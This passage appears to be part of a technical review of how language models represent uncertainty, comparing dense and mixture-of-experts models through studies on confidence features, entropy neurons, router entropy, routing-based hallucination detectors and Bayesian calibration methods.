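In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for confidence signals in the residual stream instead of in neurons. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B multiple-choice questions from MMLU and calculated the entropy over the four answer options. They called a model confident on the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy and uncertain on the quarter with the highest, and ignored the rest.

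They then used published SAEs for every layer to make two comparisons, each varying only confidence or only correctness. A feature counted as an uncertainty feature if it was more active on uncertain right answers than on confident right ones, and as an incorrectness feature if it was more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right ones. Some features met both criteria.

To see what the features do, Patel and colleagues set them to zero at the last token of the prompt and left the rest of the residual stream unchanged.

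| Features linked to | Number in Llama | Number in Gemma | Effect of suppression in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 700 | 7,766 | The worst single feature lowered accuracy by 10.21 points |
| Incorrectness only | 255 | 3,778 | 68% of the 137 tested had almost no effect on accuracy |
| Both | 102 | 934 | 55 selected features together raised accuracy from 61.91% to 63.01% and cut entropy from 0.824 to 0.205 |

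The researchers used half of the questions to choose the 55 features and the other half to measure their effect. Suppressing random features chosen by the same procedure changed almost nothing, so the effect seems specific to this group.

Patel and colleagues describe the features linked to both properties as harmful to output quality, but suppressing them probably made calibration worse. Entropy fell by 75%, while accuracy rose by only about one percentage point. The average entropy after suppression was close to 0.21, which is roughly the entropy when one of four options has a probability of 0.96 and the other three share the rest equally. A model that was typically this confident but right only 63% of the time would be badly overconfident.

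The incorrectness features are the least certain part of the result. Patel and colleagues tested thousands of features at p < 0.05 without correcting for the number of tests. Among 10,000 features unrelated to correctness, several hundred would pass by chance. False positives would also explain why suppressing most of the incorrectness features did nothing and why they predicted correctness hardly better than chance. But when the researchers split the questions at the median entropy instead, most of Llama's incorrectness features moved to the group linked to both properties rather than failing both tests. This is some evidence that they aren't just noise.

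Three of the features linked to both properties, read from layer 18 of Llama, predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of 0.787. When the model answered only if the predicted chance of being right was at least 60%, it answered 53% of the questions and was right on 81% of those. Output entropy had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.805, but it is available only after the last layer.

*SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports strong evidence that uncertainty arises in the same parts of the network that determine whether an answer is factual, based on causal tracing and ablation on eight models and five datasets, mostly of factual questions. This result is compatible with the previous one, though it seems to be the opposite, because the two concern different levels of detail. The same part of a network can produce separate features, just as one expert can perform several functions.

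### How a stated confidence reaches the output

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether a model works out its stated confidence only when asked or retrieves something it computed earlier. They used trivia questions, mainly with Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained a question, the model's own answer, a newline, instructions to rate its confidence, and a final colon, after which the model gave its rating. A transformer can't use later tokens when it processes earlier ones, so its computation at the newline can't depend on the request for a rating.

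Even so, information about confidence was already present at the newline and affected the rating. Kumaran and colleagues found a direction that separated high-confidence from low-confidence answers, and adding it at the newline raised or lowered the stated confidence. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 at the newline and in layers 30 to 35 at the final colon. Adding the direction one token after the newline had no effect.

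The newline might have held only the answer, from which later layers could compute the confidence. To test this, the researchers swapped the newline's activations between questions. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the stated confidence for a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence controlled for general disruption.

Blocking attention between particular positions showed where the information travelled. Kumaran and colleagues blocked twelve layers at a time and recorded how often the first token of the stated confidence changed:

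| Blocked connection | Ratings changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| From the newline back to the answer | About 20% | 22–28 |
| From the final colon back to the newline | About 21% | 30–36 |
| From the final colon back to the question and answer | About 10%, no more than the control | None |

The model therefore seems to gather information from the answer at the newline and retrieve it later at the colon. But most ratings stayed the same after each block, so this path is probably not the only one. These results come from a short prompt. The original prompt had more than a hundred tokens between the newline and the colon, and blocking the direct connection between them had no effect. The researchers suggest that in the longer prompt, the information travels through the tokens in between.

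The stored information was more than a copy of the token probabilities. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens explained only 8.4% of the variation in stated confidence, and the newline's activations explained substantially more. A dense and an MoE model could therefore have similar next-token distributions and still differ in the confidence they state. Kumaran and colleagues also found effects at the newline before effects at the colon in Qwen 2.5 7B. Both models are dense.

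### Which signals have a counterpart in an MoE model

These findings depend on routing to different degrees.

| Signal in dense models | What carries it | What routing could change |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stored after the answer | Attention and the residual stream | Which experts process the answer and the newline |
| Uncertainty features | The residual stream | Which experts produce each feature |
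| Detection of repeated text | Attention heads | Little directly |
| Token-frequency neurons | Single neurons in late layers | Whether the neuron runs, and the size of its effect |
| Entropy neurons | Single last-layer neurons and the final normalisation | Whether the neuron runs, and the size of its effect |

Researchers can repeat the stated-confidence experiments in an MoE model without new methods, but the results may differ because estimating whether an answer is right probably relies on factual recall, which experts help perform. Swapping the newline's activations could also change which experts run at that position. The existing control, which swaps activations between questions with similar confidence, would cause rerouting too, so comparing against it would correct for part of this problem.

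The test for uncertainty features is almost ready to run on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which have published sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of the same size. Suppressing a feature after the last layer can't cause rerouting, because no routers come after it. In Llama, the largest drop in accuracy came from suppressing a feature in layer 31, which is the last of its 32 layers if numbering starts at zero.

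Single neurons are more exposed, because both the router's choice and the gate weight affect what they add.

### An entropy neuron behind a gate

Suppose the residual stream has length 10 before the final normalisation, and an entropy neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 7.5 in a direction that the unembedding maps to zero. The new length is √(10² + 7.5²) = 12.5. The normalisation now divides by 12.5 instead of 10, so every score shrinks to 0.80 of its original size.

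In an MoE layer, the same neuron might be in an expert with a gate weight of 0.27, as in the earlier four-expert example. It then adds a vector of length 2.0, which brings the total length to 10.2 and shrinks the scores only to 0.98 times their original values. The table shows the effect on three words whose original scores are 4, 2 and 1.

| State of the neuron | Length it adds | Scores shrink to | Probability of the top word | Entropy |
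|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router doesn't select its expert | 0 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Runs with a gate weight of 0.27 | 2.0 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Dense model | 7.5 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The gate weight cuts the neuron's output to about a quarter but its effect on the scores to about a tenth. For a gate weight g, an output of length v and a residual stream of length r, the scores shrink to

r / √(r² + g²v²) ≈ 1 − g²v² / 2r²

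where the approximation holds when gv is small compared with r. The effect depends on the square of the gate weight. A token-frequency neuron loses less, because it acts directly on the scores, so a gate weight of 0.27 reduces its effect to roughly 0.27 of what it would have been.

### How an MoE model could compensate

MoE models could still have the mechanism, since training could preserve it in several ways. The simplest is to give the neuron larger output weights. To match the dense neuron at a gate weight of 0.27, it would need to add a vector of length 28 before gating. But at a gate weight of 0.73, the same neuron would shrink the scores to 0.44, so its effect would vary greatly with the gate weight. The penalty on large weights would also discourage this solution.

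Copies of the neuron in many experts would be more reliable. If every expert had a copy with the same activation, the copies would together add exactly 7.5 under Mixtral's gate rule, whichever experts ran. Under OLMoE's rule they would add less, especially when router entropy is high. With the total gate weight of 0.78 from the earlier example, the scores would shrink to 0.86 instead of 0.80. In a layer with 128 experts, the copies would use 128 neurons out of tens of thousands.

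A shared expert could hold a single copy of a confidence neuron that runs on every token, but OLMoE, Mixtral and Qwen3-30B-A3B have no shared experts. Attention heads also run on every token and could add a vector in the directions that the unembedding ignores.

An entropy neuron is useful mainly on certain tokens, such as those in repeated text. If the router reliably sent those tokens to the expert that contains the neuron, its absence from the other experts would do no harm. The choice of expert would then be part of how the model regulates its confidence.

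As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a search for entropy neurons in an MoE model. Much of the search would need only the model's weights. For each neuron in the last MoE layer, researchers would calculate how much of its output vector lies in the directions that the unembedding ignores. This would find copies in different experts as easily as a single neuron. They would then ablate the candidates on tokens where they run, once letting the final normalisation adjust and once holding its divisor fixed. They would also need to ablate copies together, because each might have little effect alone. Repeating the ablation for whole experts, shared experts and attention heads would show whether the mechanism had moved elsewhere.

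### Why attribution to single words misses the mechanism

Direct logit attribution holds the final normalisation constant, but an entropy neuron acts by changing it. In the example above, the neuron would score zero for every word even though it lowers the top word's probability from 0.84 to 0.77. Stolfo and colleagues warn that standard analyses could easily overlook the mechanism for this reason. The method of Herbst and colleagues would also give a misleading label to an expert with this role, because the words that the expert promotes most would be almost arbitrary.

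Attribution graphs that freeze the final normalisation have the same limitation. Shabalin and Piotrowski found no influential routed neurons in layers 25 to 29 of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, but if their graphs also froze the normalisation, they would have missed any entropy neurons there. Removing an expert and measuring the change in the entropy of the whole output, while letting the normalisation change, would avoid this problem.

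### Confidence in the outputs of Qwen3 models

Without experiments on the mechanisms, the closest evidence comes from the models' outputs. Tao and colleagues compared the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B with the dense Qwen3-32B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They measured confidence in three ways:

- the number from 0 to 100 that the model gave when asked for its confidence
- the hedging words in its explanation, which another language model converted to a score
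- the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in its response

One study compared a dense model with an MoE model that it describes as similar in total size and closely matched in training. It reports that the MoE model was better calibrated and better at separating right from wrong answers when confidence was judged by hedging words. According to the study, few comparable pairs exist, and further comparisons must show whether MoE models have a general advantage.

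The full results are more mixed than this account suggests. The table also includes the dense Qwen3-14B. In thinking mode, a Qwen3 model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Lower ECE and higher AUROC are better.

| Model and mode | Accuracy | ECE, stated number | ECE, hedging | ECE, token probability | AUROC, stated number | AUROC, hedging | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
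| 30B-A3B (MoE), non-thinking | 0.662 | 0.264 | 0.243 | 0.269 | 0.733 | 0.748 | 0.733 |
| 32B (dense), non-thinking | 0.697 | 0.228 | 0.218 | 0.149 | 0.689 | 0.705 | 0.688 |
| 14B (dense), non-thinking | 0.632 | 0.266 | 0.247 | 0.292 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.700 |
| 30B-A3B (MoE), thinking | 0.861 | 0.068 | 0.052 | 0.080 | 0.794 | 0.788 | 0.791 |
| 32B (dense), thinking | 0.841 | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.042 | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.791 |
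| 14B (dense), thinking | 0.829 | 0.096 | 0.084 | 0.090 | 0.750 | 0.752 | 0.809 |

In non-thinking mode, the 32B model was better calibrated on all three measures, including hedging. In thinking mode, the MoE model was better calibrated on the two verbal measures, but the 32B model was better on token probability. The MoE model had a higher AUROC in five of the six comparisons and tied in the other.

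Much of the difference in calibration comes from differences in accuracy. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, adding ECE to accuracy gives an average stated confidence in non-thinking mode of 0.926 for the MoE model and 0.925 for the 32B model, so the 32B model had a lower ECE because it was right more often.

Tao and colleagues also measured confidence by sampling ten more answers and counting how many agreed with the original. By this measure, the 32B model did better than the MoE model, with an ECE of 0.082 against 0.155 and an AUROC of 0.817 against 0.789. The MoE model's advantage therefore doesn't hold for every measure of confidence.

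The two models also had different post-training. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists Qwen3-30B-A3B among the models that learned from a larger "teacher" model. Qwen3-32B isn't on that list and was one of the two possible teachers. In the last phase, the Qwen team trained each student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on text the student had written. This directly shapes the student's confidence, so some apparent effects of the architecture may come from the teacher.

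Post-training can change AUROC by much more than the difference between these models. For the MoE model, Tao and colleagues measured an AUROC from token probabilities of 0.558 before post-training and 0.733 afterwards in non-thinking mode, a gain of 0.175. The MoE and 32B models differed by only 0.045 on the same measure.

Qwen3-14B is a better match for the MoE model in post-training because it was also one of the students, although the technical report doesn't list each student's teacher. Their base versions also perform about equally well. The MoE model had a lower ECE than Qwen3-14B on all six measures and a higher AUROC on five. This is better evidence for an MoE advantage than the pair that Tao and colleagues chose, but the MoE model was also about three percentage points more accurate in both modes. When Tao and colleagues measured confidence by agreement between samples, the 32B model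 ranked first, the MoE model second and the 14B model last, the same order as for accuracy. Greater ability could therefore explain at least part of the MoE model's advantage over the 14B model.

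## What the router's scores say about uncertainty

For every token, each MoE layer computes a probability for every expert and a separate output from each selected expert. Dense models have neither, and some researchers use these quantities to detect when an MoE model is unsure or wrong. They are useful only if they predict errors better than signals that dense models also provide, such as the entropy of the output.

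### Router entropy, disagreement and expert use

Router entropy is the entropy of the router's probabilities over all the experts in a layer. In the four-expert example, the probabilities 0.57, 0.21, 0.19 and 0.03 give an entropy of about 1.06 nats, and the maximum for four experts is 1.39. The maximum for OLMoE's 64 experts is 4.16 nats, so comparisons between models should use entropy as a share of its maximum, which is 0.77 in the example.

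The entropy of the router's probabilities doesn't measure how close the choice of experts was. Suppose the router picks two of four experts. Probabilities of 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.79 nats, although the top two are far above the rest. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.034, 0.033 and 0.033 have an entropy of only 0.43 nats, although the second is barely above the third and fourth.

Expert disagreement compares the outputs of the selected experts. Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, measure the opposite, similarity:

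similarity = Σ_i Σ_j g_i g_j cos(e_i, e_j)

Here e_i is the output of selected expert i, g_i is its router probability, and cos is 1 for outputs that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The score is hard to interpret because it also depends on the router probabilities. Two identical outputs with probabilities of 0.57 and 0.21 score 0.61, because the probabilities don't sum to one. Rescaling them to 0.73 and 0.27 fixes the sum, but two perpendicular outputs then score 0.61 as well. As defined, similarity falls when the router spreads probability over experts it doesn't select, even if the selected ones agree completely.

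Expert use describes a whole sequence instead of one token. For each expert, one adds up its router probabilities on the tokens where it ran and divides by the total for all experts, which gives its share u_i. Two numbers summarise how even the shares are:

Gini impurity = 1 − Σ u_i², effective number of experts = 1 / Σ u_i²

Shares of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0 give an impurity of 0.62 and an effective number of 2.6. Both depend only on Σ u_i², so within one layer they rank sequences in the same order.

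### Does an undecided router mean an uncertain model?

The argument for using router entropy to measure uncertainty is that a router learns which experts suit which tokens, so a few experts score clearly higher than the rest on familiar input. If none does, the input probably lies outside what the model has learned, and the model's output is less reliable.

Fonseca and colleagues connect this argument to a standard distinction. Imagine many versions of a model, all compatible with the training data. The uncertainty of their average prediction has two parts:

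total uncertainty = average uncertainty within each version + disagreement between versions

Suppose two versions of a model both give a coin a 50% chance of heads. Their average prediction has an entropy of 0.69 nats, all of it from the uncertainty within each version. If one version instead says 99% and the other 1%, the average has the same entropy, but 0.64 nats of it now comes from disagreement between them. Uncertainty within each version is called aleatoric, and it would remain however much the model learned. Disagreement between versions is called epistemic uncertainty. It reflects missing knowledge, so it should be a better warning of a false answer.

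Fonseca and colleagues use routing signals as a stand-in for the disagreement between versions. They cite work by Pavlitska and colleagues on image segmentation, in which disagreement between experts tracked epistemic uncertainty, but acknowledge that the formal link does not hold for language models.

The analogy is also weak because each version in the coin example predicts the whole outcome, whereas each expert's output is only one part of a sum. Experts whose outputs point in different directions may be contributing to the same prediction. For example, after "The capital of Canada is the city of", one expert might raise the scores of city names and another the scores of words connected with Canada. Their outputs could be perpendicular and still jointly produce "Ottawa".

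Treating router entropy as a measure of uncertainty requires further assumptions. A near-tie between experts matters only if they would do different things. If experts 2 and 3 in the example were near-copies, the router could split its probability between them without affecting the answer.

Load balancing may also flatten the router's scores for reasons unrelated to what the model knows. The balancing loss uses averages over a batch, so it doesn't require an even distribution for each token. With four experts, the loss is at its minimum if the router gives every expert a probability of 0.25 for each token, but also if it gives nearly all of each token's probability to one expert and the tokens divide evenly among the experts. If training enforces balance within small slices of text, however, the router has to send similar tokens to different experts. Similar tokens have similar logits, so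 this is easiest when several experts are nearly tied. Router entropy would then be high even on ordinary text. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect, but OLMoE's router usually produces a fairly flat distribution, in which the eight selected experts together receive only about 40% of the probability.

A router can also give its chosen experts high probabilities when the model can't predict the next token. In "The capital of Burkina Faso is the city of", the last token is clearly followed by a city name. The router may send that last token to the same experts as the last token of the sentence about Canada, with the same high probabilities, whether or not those experts can supply "Ouagadougou". The gap in knowledge appears only after the experts have run, so at best it could affect the scores of routers in later layers.

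### A flat router and experts that disagree

Saliencro, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure*, treat flat router scores and disagreement among experts as separate signals of uncertainty. They froze two dense models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and added 16 LoRA adapters to each adapted module to serve as experts. Each adapter is a pair of small matrices that corrects the module's output, and a trained router selects among the adapters. These experts are much smaller than those in an MoE language model, so the results may not hold for full-size experts trained from scratch.

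Their method, CARE, varies the number of experts per token. It adds experts in order of router probability until their total reaches a threshold, so a flat router leads to more experts. With a threshold of 0.75, the four-expert example would get two, and a router that gave each expert 0.25 would get three. CARE then adds up to two more experts if the outputs of the first ones disagree:

D = 1 − ‖Σ g_i e_i‖² / Σ g_i ‖e_i‖²

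The gate weights g_i here sum to one. D is 0 if all outputs are identical and approaches 1 if they cancel out. For two experts with outputs of equal length, it takes these values:

| Gate weights | Entropy of the two weights | D, identical outputs | D, perpendicular outputs | D, opposite outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

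The first row shows why a flat router is ambiguous, since the experts can fully agree or completely oppose each other at the same entropy. Saliencro and colleagues introduced D mainly for cases where the router is decisive but the experts disagree. The second row shows that D stays low in such a case because it gives little weight to the second expert. CARE adds experts only when D exceeds 0.55, which is impossible with gate weights of 0.95 and 0.05 and outputs of equal length. If the threshold admits only one expert, D is always zero. An unweighted comparison of the outputs would better separate expert disagreement from router entropy.

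This may be why the disagreement step didn't improve accuracy. At an average of four experts per token, accuracy was 52.8% with a fixed number, 53.7% with the router's probabilities alone, and still 53.7% with disagreement added.

Disagreement helped more in a test of whether a question came from the usual data or a shifted set. Alone, it had an AUROC of 0.668. Router entropy had 0.640 in the same comparison and 0.651 in another, and the model's highest output probability also had 0.640. The best blend of disagreement and entropy reached only 0.671, so entropy added almost nothing. Disagreement's advantage is small. Saliencro and colleagues also describe the shifted questions as "harder-and-flatter". If "flatter" refers to the router's probabilities, the choice of questions favours router-based signals.

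The number of experts CARE used on different subjects also suggests that decisive routing doesn't imply a correct answer. CARE used an average of 3.6 experts on MMLU and 4.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The adapted Llama model answered 41.8% of MMLU questions and 59.7% of GSM8K problems correctly, so the router was apparently more decisive on the test where the model was wrong more often. The comparison is rough, because written calculations may need more experts for reasons unrelated to uncertainty.

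### A hallucination detector built on routing

Fonseca and colleagues tested routing signals in the instruction-tuned versions of OLMoE and Gemma 4 26B-A4B, both full-size MoE models. Their detector, InnerExpert, estimates the probability that each generated token is part of a hallucination (false or unsupported content).

Each model answered 2,318 news questions from 2024 and 2025 twice, once with a supporting passage in the prompt and once without. Another language model, GLM-5.1, compared the answers with the evidence and marked the unsupported words. Fonseca and colleagues then trained five kinds of classifier on these labels, using six routing signals and two standard ones:

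- router entropy
- the similarity of the selected experts' outputs
- each expert's share of use so far
- the Gini impurity of those shares
- the effective number of experts
- a measure of how varied each selected expert's outputs have been so far
- the same measure for the hidden states between layers (standard)
- the summed logarithms of each token's attention to itself (standard)

For OLMoE, this gives 1,360 numbers per token, of which 1,024 are the shares of 64 experts in each of 16 layers. An answer's score is the highest score among its tokens. The tests used news questions from the first half of 2026 and four other question sets.

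InnerExpert reached an AUROC of up to 0.91 for whole answers, using boosted decision trees on Gemma, and 0.76 for single tokens, using logistic regression on OLMoE. The table shows averages over the five test sets, with the tree-based version of InnerExpert in the last row.

| Signal or detector | OLMoE, answer | OLMoE, token | Gemma, answer | Gemma, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router entropy | 0.565 | 0.574 | 0.327 | 0.446 |
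| Expert similarity | 0.397 | 0.442 | 0.717 | 0.437 |
| Variety of expert outputs | 0.693 | 0.640 | 0.722 | 0.466 |
| Expert entropy | 0.613 | 0.574 | 0.884 | 0.591 |
| Gini impurity of expert use | 0.599 | 0.561 | 0.824 | 0.626 |
| Effective number of experts | 0.685 | 0.675 | 0.784 | 0.602 |
| Variety of hidden states (standard) | 0.817 | 0.605 | 0.722 | 0.551 |
| Attention score (standard) | 0.748 | 0.303 | 0.799 | 0.313 |
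| Output entropy (standard) | 0.381 | 0.639 | 0.604 | 0.541 |
| Perplexity (standard) | 0.172 | – | 0.608 | – |
| HaluNet, a trained detector without routing signals | 0.851 | – | 0.901 | – |
| InnerExpert | 0.882 | 0.736 | 0.912 | 0.753 |

Router entropy was only slightly better than chance at distinguishing hallucinated answers from supported ones on OLMoE. On Gemma, hallucinated answers tended to have lower router entropy than supported ones, the opposite of what the argument predicts. Expert similarity was above 0.5 for Gemma's answers and below 0.5 for OLMoE's, so low similarity can't mean the same thing in both models.

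The measures of expert use did better, especially on Gemma. Used alone, "expert entropy" (apparently the entropy of the usage shares) came close to HaluNet. But the results seem to depend heavily on how Fonseca and colleagues combined values across layers and tokens. The Gini impurity and the effective number of experts rank cases identically within a layer, so their AUROCs would be the same there, but in the table they differ by up to 0.114.

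### How much the routing signals add

The published results don't answer this question. In the ablation, Fonseca and colleagues compared each signal alone with the full detector, but they didn't train a classifier on only the standard signals. InnerExpert's lead over any single signal may therefore come from training a classifier on more than a thousand numbers, regardless of what those numbers measure.

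The closest comparison is with HaluNet, another trained detector, which uses token probabilities, output entropy and hidden states. InnerExpert leads it by 0.031 on OLMoE and 0.011 on Gemma. Even this lead can't be attributed to routing, because the two detectors use different standard signals and classifiers, and Fonseca and colleagues had to rebuild HaluNet from its published description. On Gemma, only one of InnerExpert's five classifiers beat HaluNet. InnerExpert also tripled OLMoE's generation time, while HaluNet increased it by about 10%.

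Low figures in the table can also mislead, because a trained classifier can use a signal in reverse. Perplexity, which is high when a model gives its own words low probability, has an AUROC of 0.172 on OLMoE. Reversing it gives 0.828, higher than any single routing signal on that model. For single tokens, the reversed attention score reaches 0.697 on OLMoE and 0.687 on Gemma, also higher than every routing signal.

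The attention score may only reflect how far into an answer a token is. It is a sum of logarithms of numbers no larger than one, so it falls or stays level with each new token. Measures of expert use also change with length. Suppose the first token runs experts 1 and 2 with weights 0.73 and 0.27, and the second runs experts 3 and 4 with the same weights. The effective number of experts rises from 1.65 to 3.3, although both choices were equally certain.

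Answer length could predict the labels here. In the examples that Fonseca and colleagues print, Gemma's supported answers include "19%" and "Queen Mary 2", while its answers without evidence are mostly full sentences. The researchers report no baseline that uses only answer length or token position.

The labels also depend strongly on whether the prompt contained evidence. In the training data, GLM-5.1 marked 85.4% of Gemma's answers as hallucinated when the prompt contained no evidence, and 13.3% when it did. For OLMoE the figures were 99.7% and 66.2%. The counts imply that a detector using only the presence of evidence in the prompt would have an AUROC of 0.86 for Gemma and 0.80 for OLMoE on these data. InnerExpert may therefore partly detect whether the model was drawing on a supplied text, which could be useful but isn't the same as detecting uncertainty about a fact.

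An answer can also be true without being supported by the evidence. For a question about a film award, the evidence mentioned the director of "Barbie" but did not name her. Gemma correctly answered "Greta Gerwig", and GLM-5.1 marked the answer as hallucinated. A human annotator agreed with GLM-5.1 on 86.5% of 200 answers, a sample that deliberately included many difficult cases. OLMoE gave only 19 supported answers out of 400 on two of the test sets and 22 out of 400 on a third, so its AUROC on these sets is imprecise.

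A better test would train the same classifiers with and without the routing signals. Both versions would also receive the output entropy and the token's position, and the researchers would score answers with evidence separately from those without it.

### Treating the router's scores as uncertain

Router entropy doesn't measure how reliable the router's logits are. In the four-expert example, experts 2 and 3 have logits of 1.0 and 0.9. The two experts may be about equally suitable for the token, or the training data may have contained so few similar tokens that the logits could easily have been 0.2 and 1.7.

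In the master's thesis *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, Li (2025) tried to separate these cases by making the routing probabilistic. The thesis compares six methods on Granite-3.1 3B, an IBM MoE model with 40 experts per layer. Three methods treat the router's weights as uncertain, two the logits, and one the selection of experts. In the most successful method, a small added network predicts a mean and a variance for each logit, along with how the logits vary together. The router draws many sets of logits from this distribution and averages the resulting probabilities. The variance provides a second signal, which is high when the logits themselves are uncertain.

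Li trained the model on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tested whether each signal could be used to distinguish these questions from others. The figures are AUROC scores.

| Signal | Easy science | Harder science | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard router: output entropy | 0.611 | 0.687 | 0.783 | 0.762 |
| Standard router: router entropy | 0.612 | 0.633 | 0.683 | 0.679 |
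| Probabilistic router: output entropy | 0.613 | 0.713 | 0.843 | 0.853 |
| Probabilistic router: router entropy | 0.615 | 0.652 | 0.677 | 0.692 |
| Probabilistic router: logit variance | 0.609 | 0.709 | 0.834 | 0.844 |

With the standard router, router entropy was clearly worse than output entropy in three of the four comparisons and equal in the fourth. Making the routing probabilistic hardly improved router entropy. Logit variance did much better, which supports the distinction between even scores and unreliable ones.

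The thesis concludes that router-level signals decisively outperform the entropy of the output. That is true on law and medicine if one compares the new router's logit variance with the old model's output entropy. But within the same probabilistic model, output entropy was slightly better than logit variance on all four. So the router's uncertainty seems to reach the output, and someone who can already read the output gains little from also reading the router. Also, the test measures whether a question is unfamiliar, not whether the model will get it wrong.

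The probabilistic router was more stable. When Li added a little noise to the router's input, the overlap between the experts selected before and after (1 means identical sets) was 0.65 with the standard router and 0.90 with the best probabilistic one. Calibration error on OpenBookQA also fell, from 25.2% to 1.5%. Accuracy there stayed about the same, but on medical questions it fell from 55% to 49%.

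These gains don't show that rigid routing caused the overconfidence. Li started from a fine-tuned model with large calibration errors and trained the new routers further. The thesis doesn't compare the new routers with temperature scaling, which divides the model's output scores by a constant and often removes much of this kind of overconfidence without changing the router.

### Treating the experts' weights as uncertain

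Dialameh, Rajabzadeh and colleagues (2025) leave the router unchanged in a paper with nearly the same title, *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models*, and treat the weights of each expert's output matrix as uncertain. After ordinary fine-tuning, they use the Laplace approximation to fit a bell curve around the trained value of these weights. The more a small change in the weights would lower the probability of the training data, the narrower the curve.

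Routing still matters, because an expert's weights are constrained only by the tokens it receives. In a one-weight version of the calculation, the variance is

1 / (F + λ)

where F grows with each token the expert processes and λ is a constant. If each token adds 0.01 to F and λ is 1, an expert that has received 10,000 tokens has a variance of about 0.01, and one that has received 100 has a variance of 0.5. The model's prediction becomes less confident when the router selects experts with little relevant training. This is a more direct measure of missing knowledge than router entropy, since the router can be completely decisive about sending a token to an expert that has seen few like it.

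The table gives expected calibration error, in percent, before and after treatment for both studies. For Li's thesis it shows the best probabilistic router.

| Test | Granite-3.1 3B, uncertain logits | Qwen1.5-MoE, uncertain expert weights | DeepSeekMoE-16B, uncertain expert weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 25.2 → 1.5 | 16.1 → 5.8 | 16.4 → 5.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 20.1 → 1.2 | 31.0 → 7.5 | 23.3 → 8.1 |
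| ARC-Easy | – | 13.4 → 4.9 | 10.8 → 4.9 |
| SciQ | 22.3 → 1.3 | – | – |
| MedMCQA | 18.3 → 2.2 | – | – |
| WinoGrande-S | – | 31.2 → 3.1 | 32.6 → 2.5 |
| WinoGrande-M | – | 23.0 → 6.5 | 23.3 → 6.5 |
| MMLU | – | 14.0 → 11.5 | 10.1 → 11.5 |

Dialameh and colleagues state that their method had the lowest calibration error on every test for DeepSeekMoE, but in their figures the error on MMLU rose. Accuracy changed little in either model.

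They also left out a quarter of the layers at a time. On OpenBookQA, omitting the first quarter raised Qwen1.5-MoE's calibration error from 5.8% to 13.5%, while omitting the last quarter raised it only to 6.6%. Dialameh and colleagues infer that early experts encode more information about uncertainty. A simpler explanation is that a change to early weights affects every later layer, so uncertainty about them adds the most variation to the prediction. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the finding that dense models regulate confidence in their last layers.

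Most of the improvement in calibration doesn't depend on experts. When Dialameh and colleagues applied the same approximation to LoRA adapters instead of expert weights, they got about nine-tenths of the reduction in calibration error in both models, averaged over the six tests.

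## Whether the model acts on what its router reveals

InnerExpert detects false answers partly from the router's scores, so those scores may well carry information about errors. That doesn't mean the model uses the information. There are three separate claims here:

- A researcher can read a signal from the router, such as whether a reasoning step is wrong.
- Changing the router's scores changes the output.
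- The output changes because of that signal.

The first claim can be true without the third. Suppose the selected experts in a layer all have router logits above 1.0, and another expert has a logit of −3.0 on correct steps and −2.5 on erroneous ones. A probe could detect every error from that one logit. But the expert never runs, and under Mixtral's gate rule the layer's output is the same for either logit, so the difference cannot affect what the model does.

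The second claim doesn't establish the third either. Sending tokens to other experts can change the output by disrupting the computation, whatever information the new scores carry. Athmaram and colleagues forced a clock-time route and the model wrote digits, which shows that routes affect text, but not that the model uses every signal a probe can find in them.

A monitor that warns of errors relies only on the first claim. Correcting errors by editing the route relies on the second, and also on the third if the edit is meant to work by changing the error signal.

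### Reading the type of reasoning step

Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *Routes of Reasoning*, tested the first claim on the long solutions that reasoning models write before they answer. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B solve 330 mathematics problems and split its solutions into 78,955 sentences and clauses. GPT-5.5 labelled each as planning, execution (deriving a new result), restatement, fact, reflection (checking or doubting earlier work) or conclusion. A linear probe then predicted the label from the activations at a single token. They scored the probe by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the six labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

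| What the probe reads | Numbers per token | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Router logits, layer 12 | 128 | 0.608 |
| Residual stream, layer 14 (the best layer) | 2,048 | 0.658 |
| Router logits, layers 8 to 16 | 1,152 | 0.659 |
| Residual stream, layers 8 to 16, compressed | 1,152 | 0.657 |
| Nothing (always the most frequent label) | – | 0.096 |

Router logits from one layer score five points below the best residual layer, and those from nine layers together match it. But the fourth row suggests that the router is not special. For that row, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng compressed each layer's residual stream to 128 numbers by keeping the directions in which it varies most, without using the labels or the router's weights, and the result was just as good. The router logits may therefore carry the signal simply because they are a fairly rich summary of the hidden state.

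The probe doesn't depend only on telltale words such as "Wait". On whole segments with their neighbouring context, router features scored 0.709, compared with 0.566 for a classifier based on word counts. The signal also carried over between subjects. The ten experts most associated with a label on one dataset could be used to identify segments with that label on another, with an average AUROC of 0.768 in layer 36.

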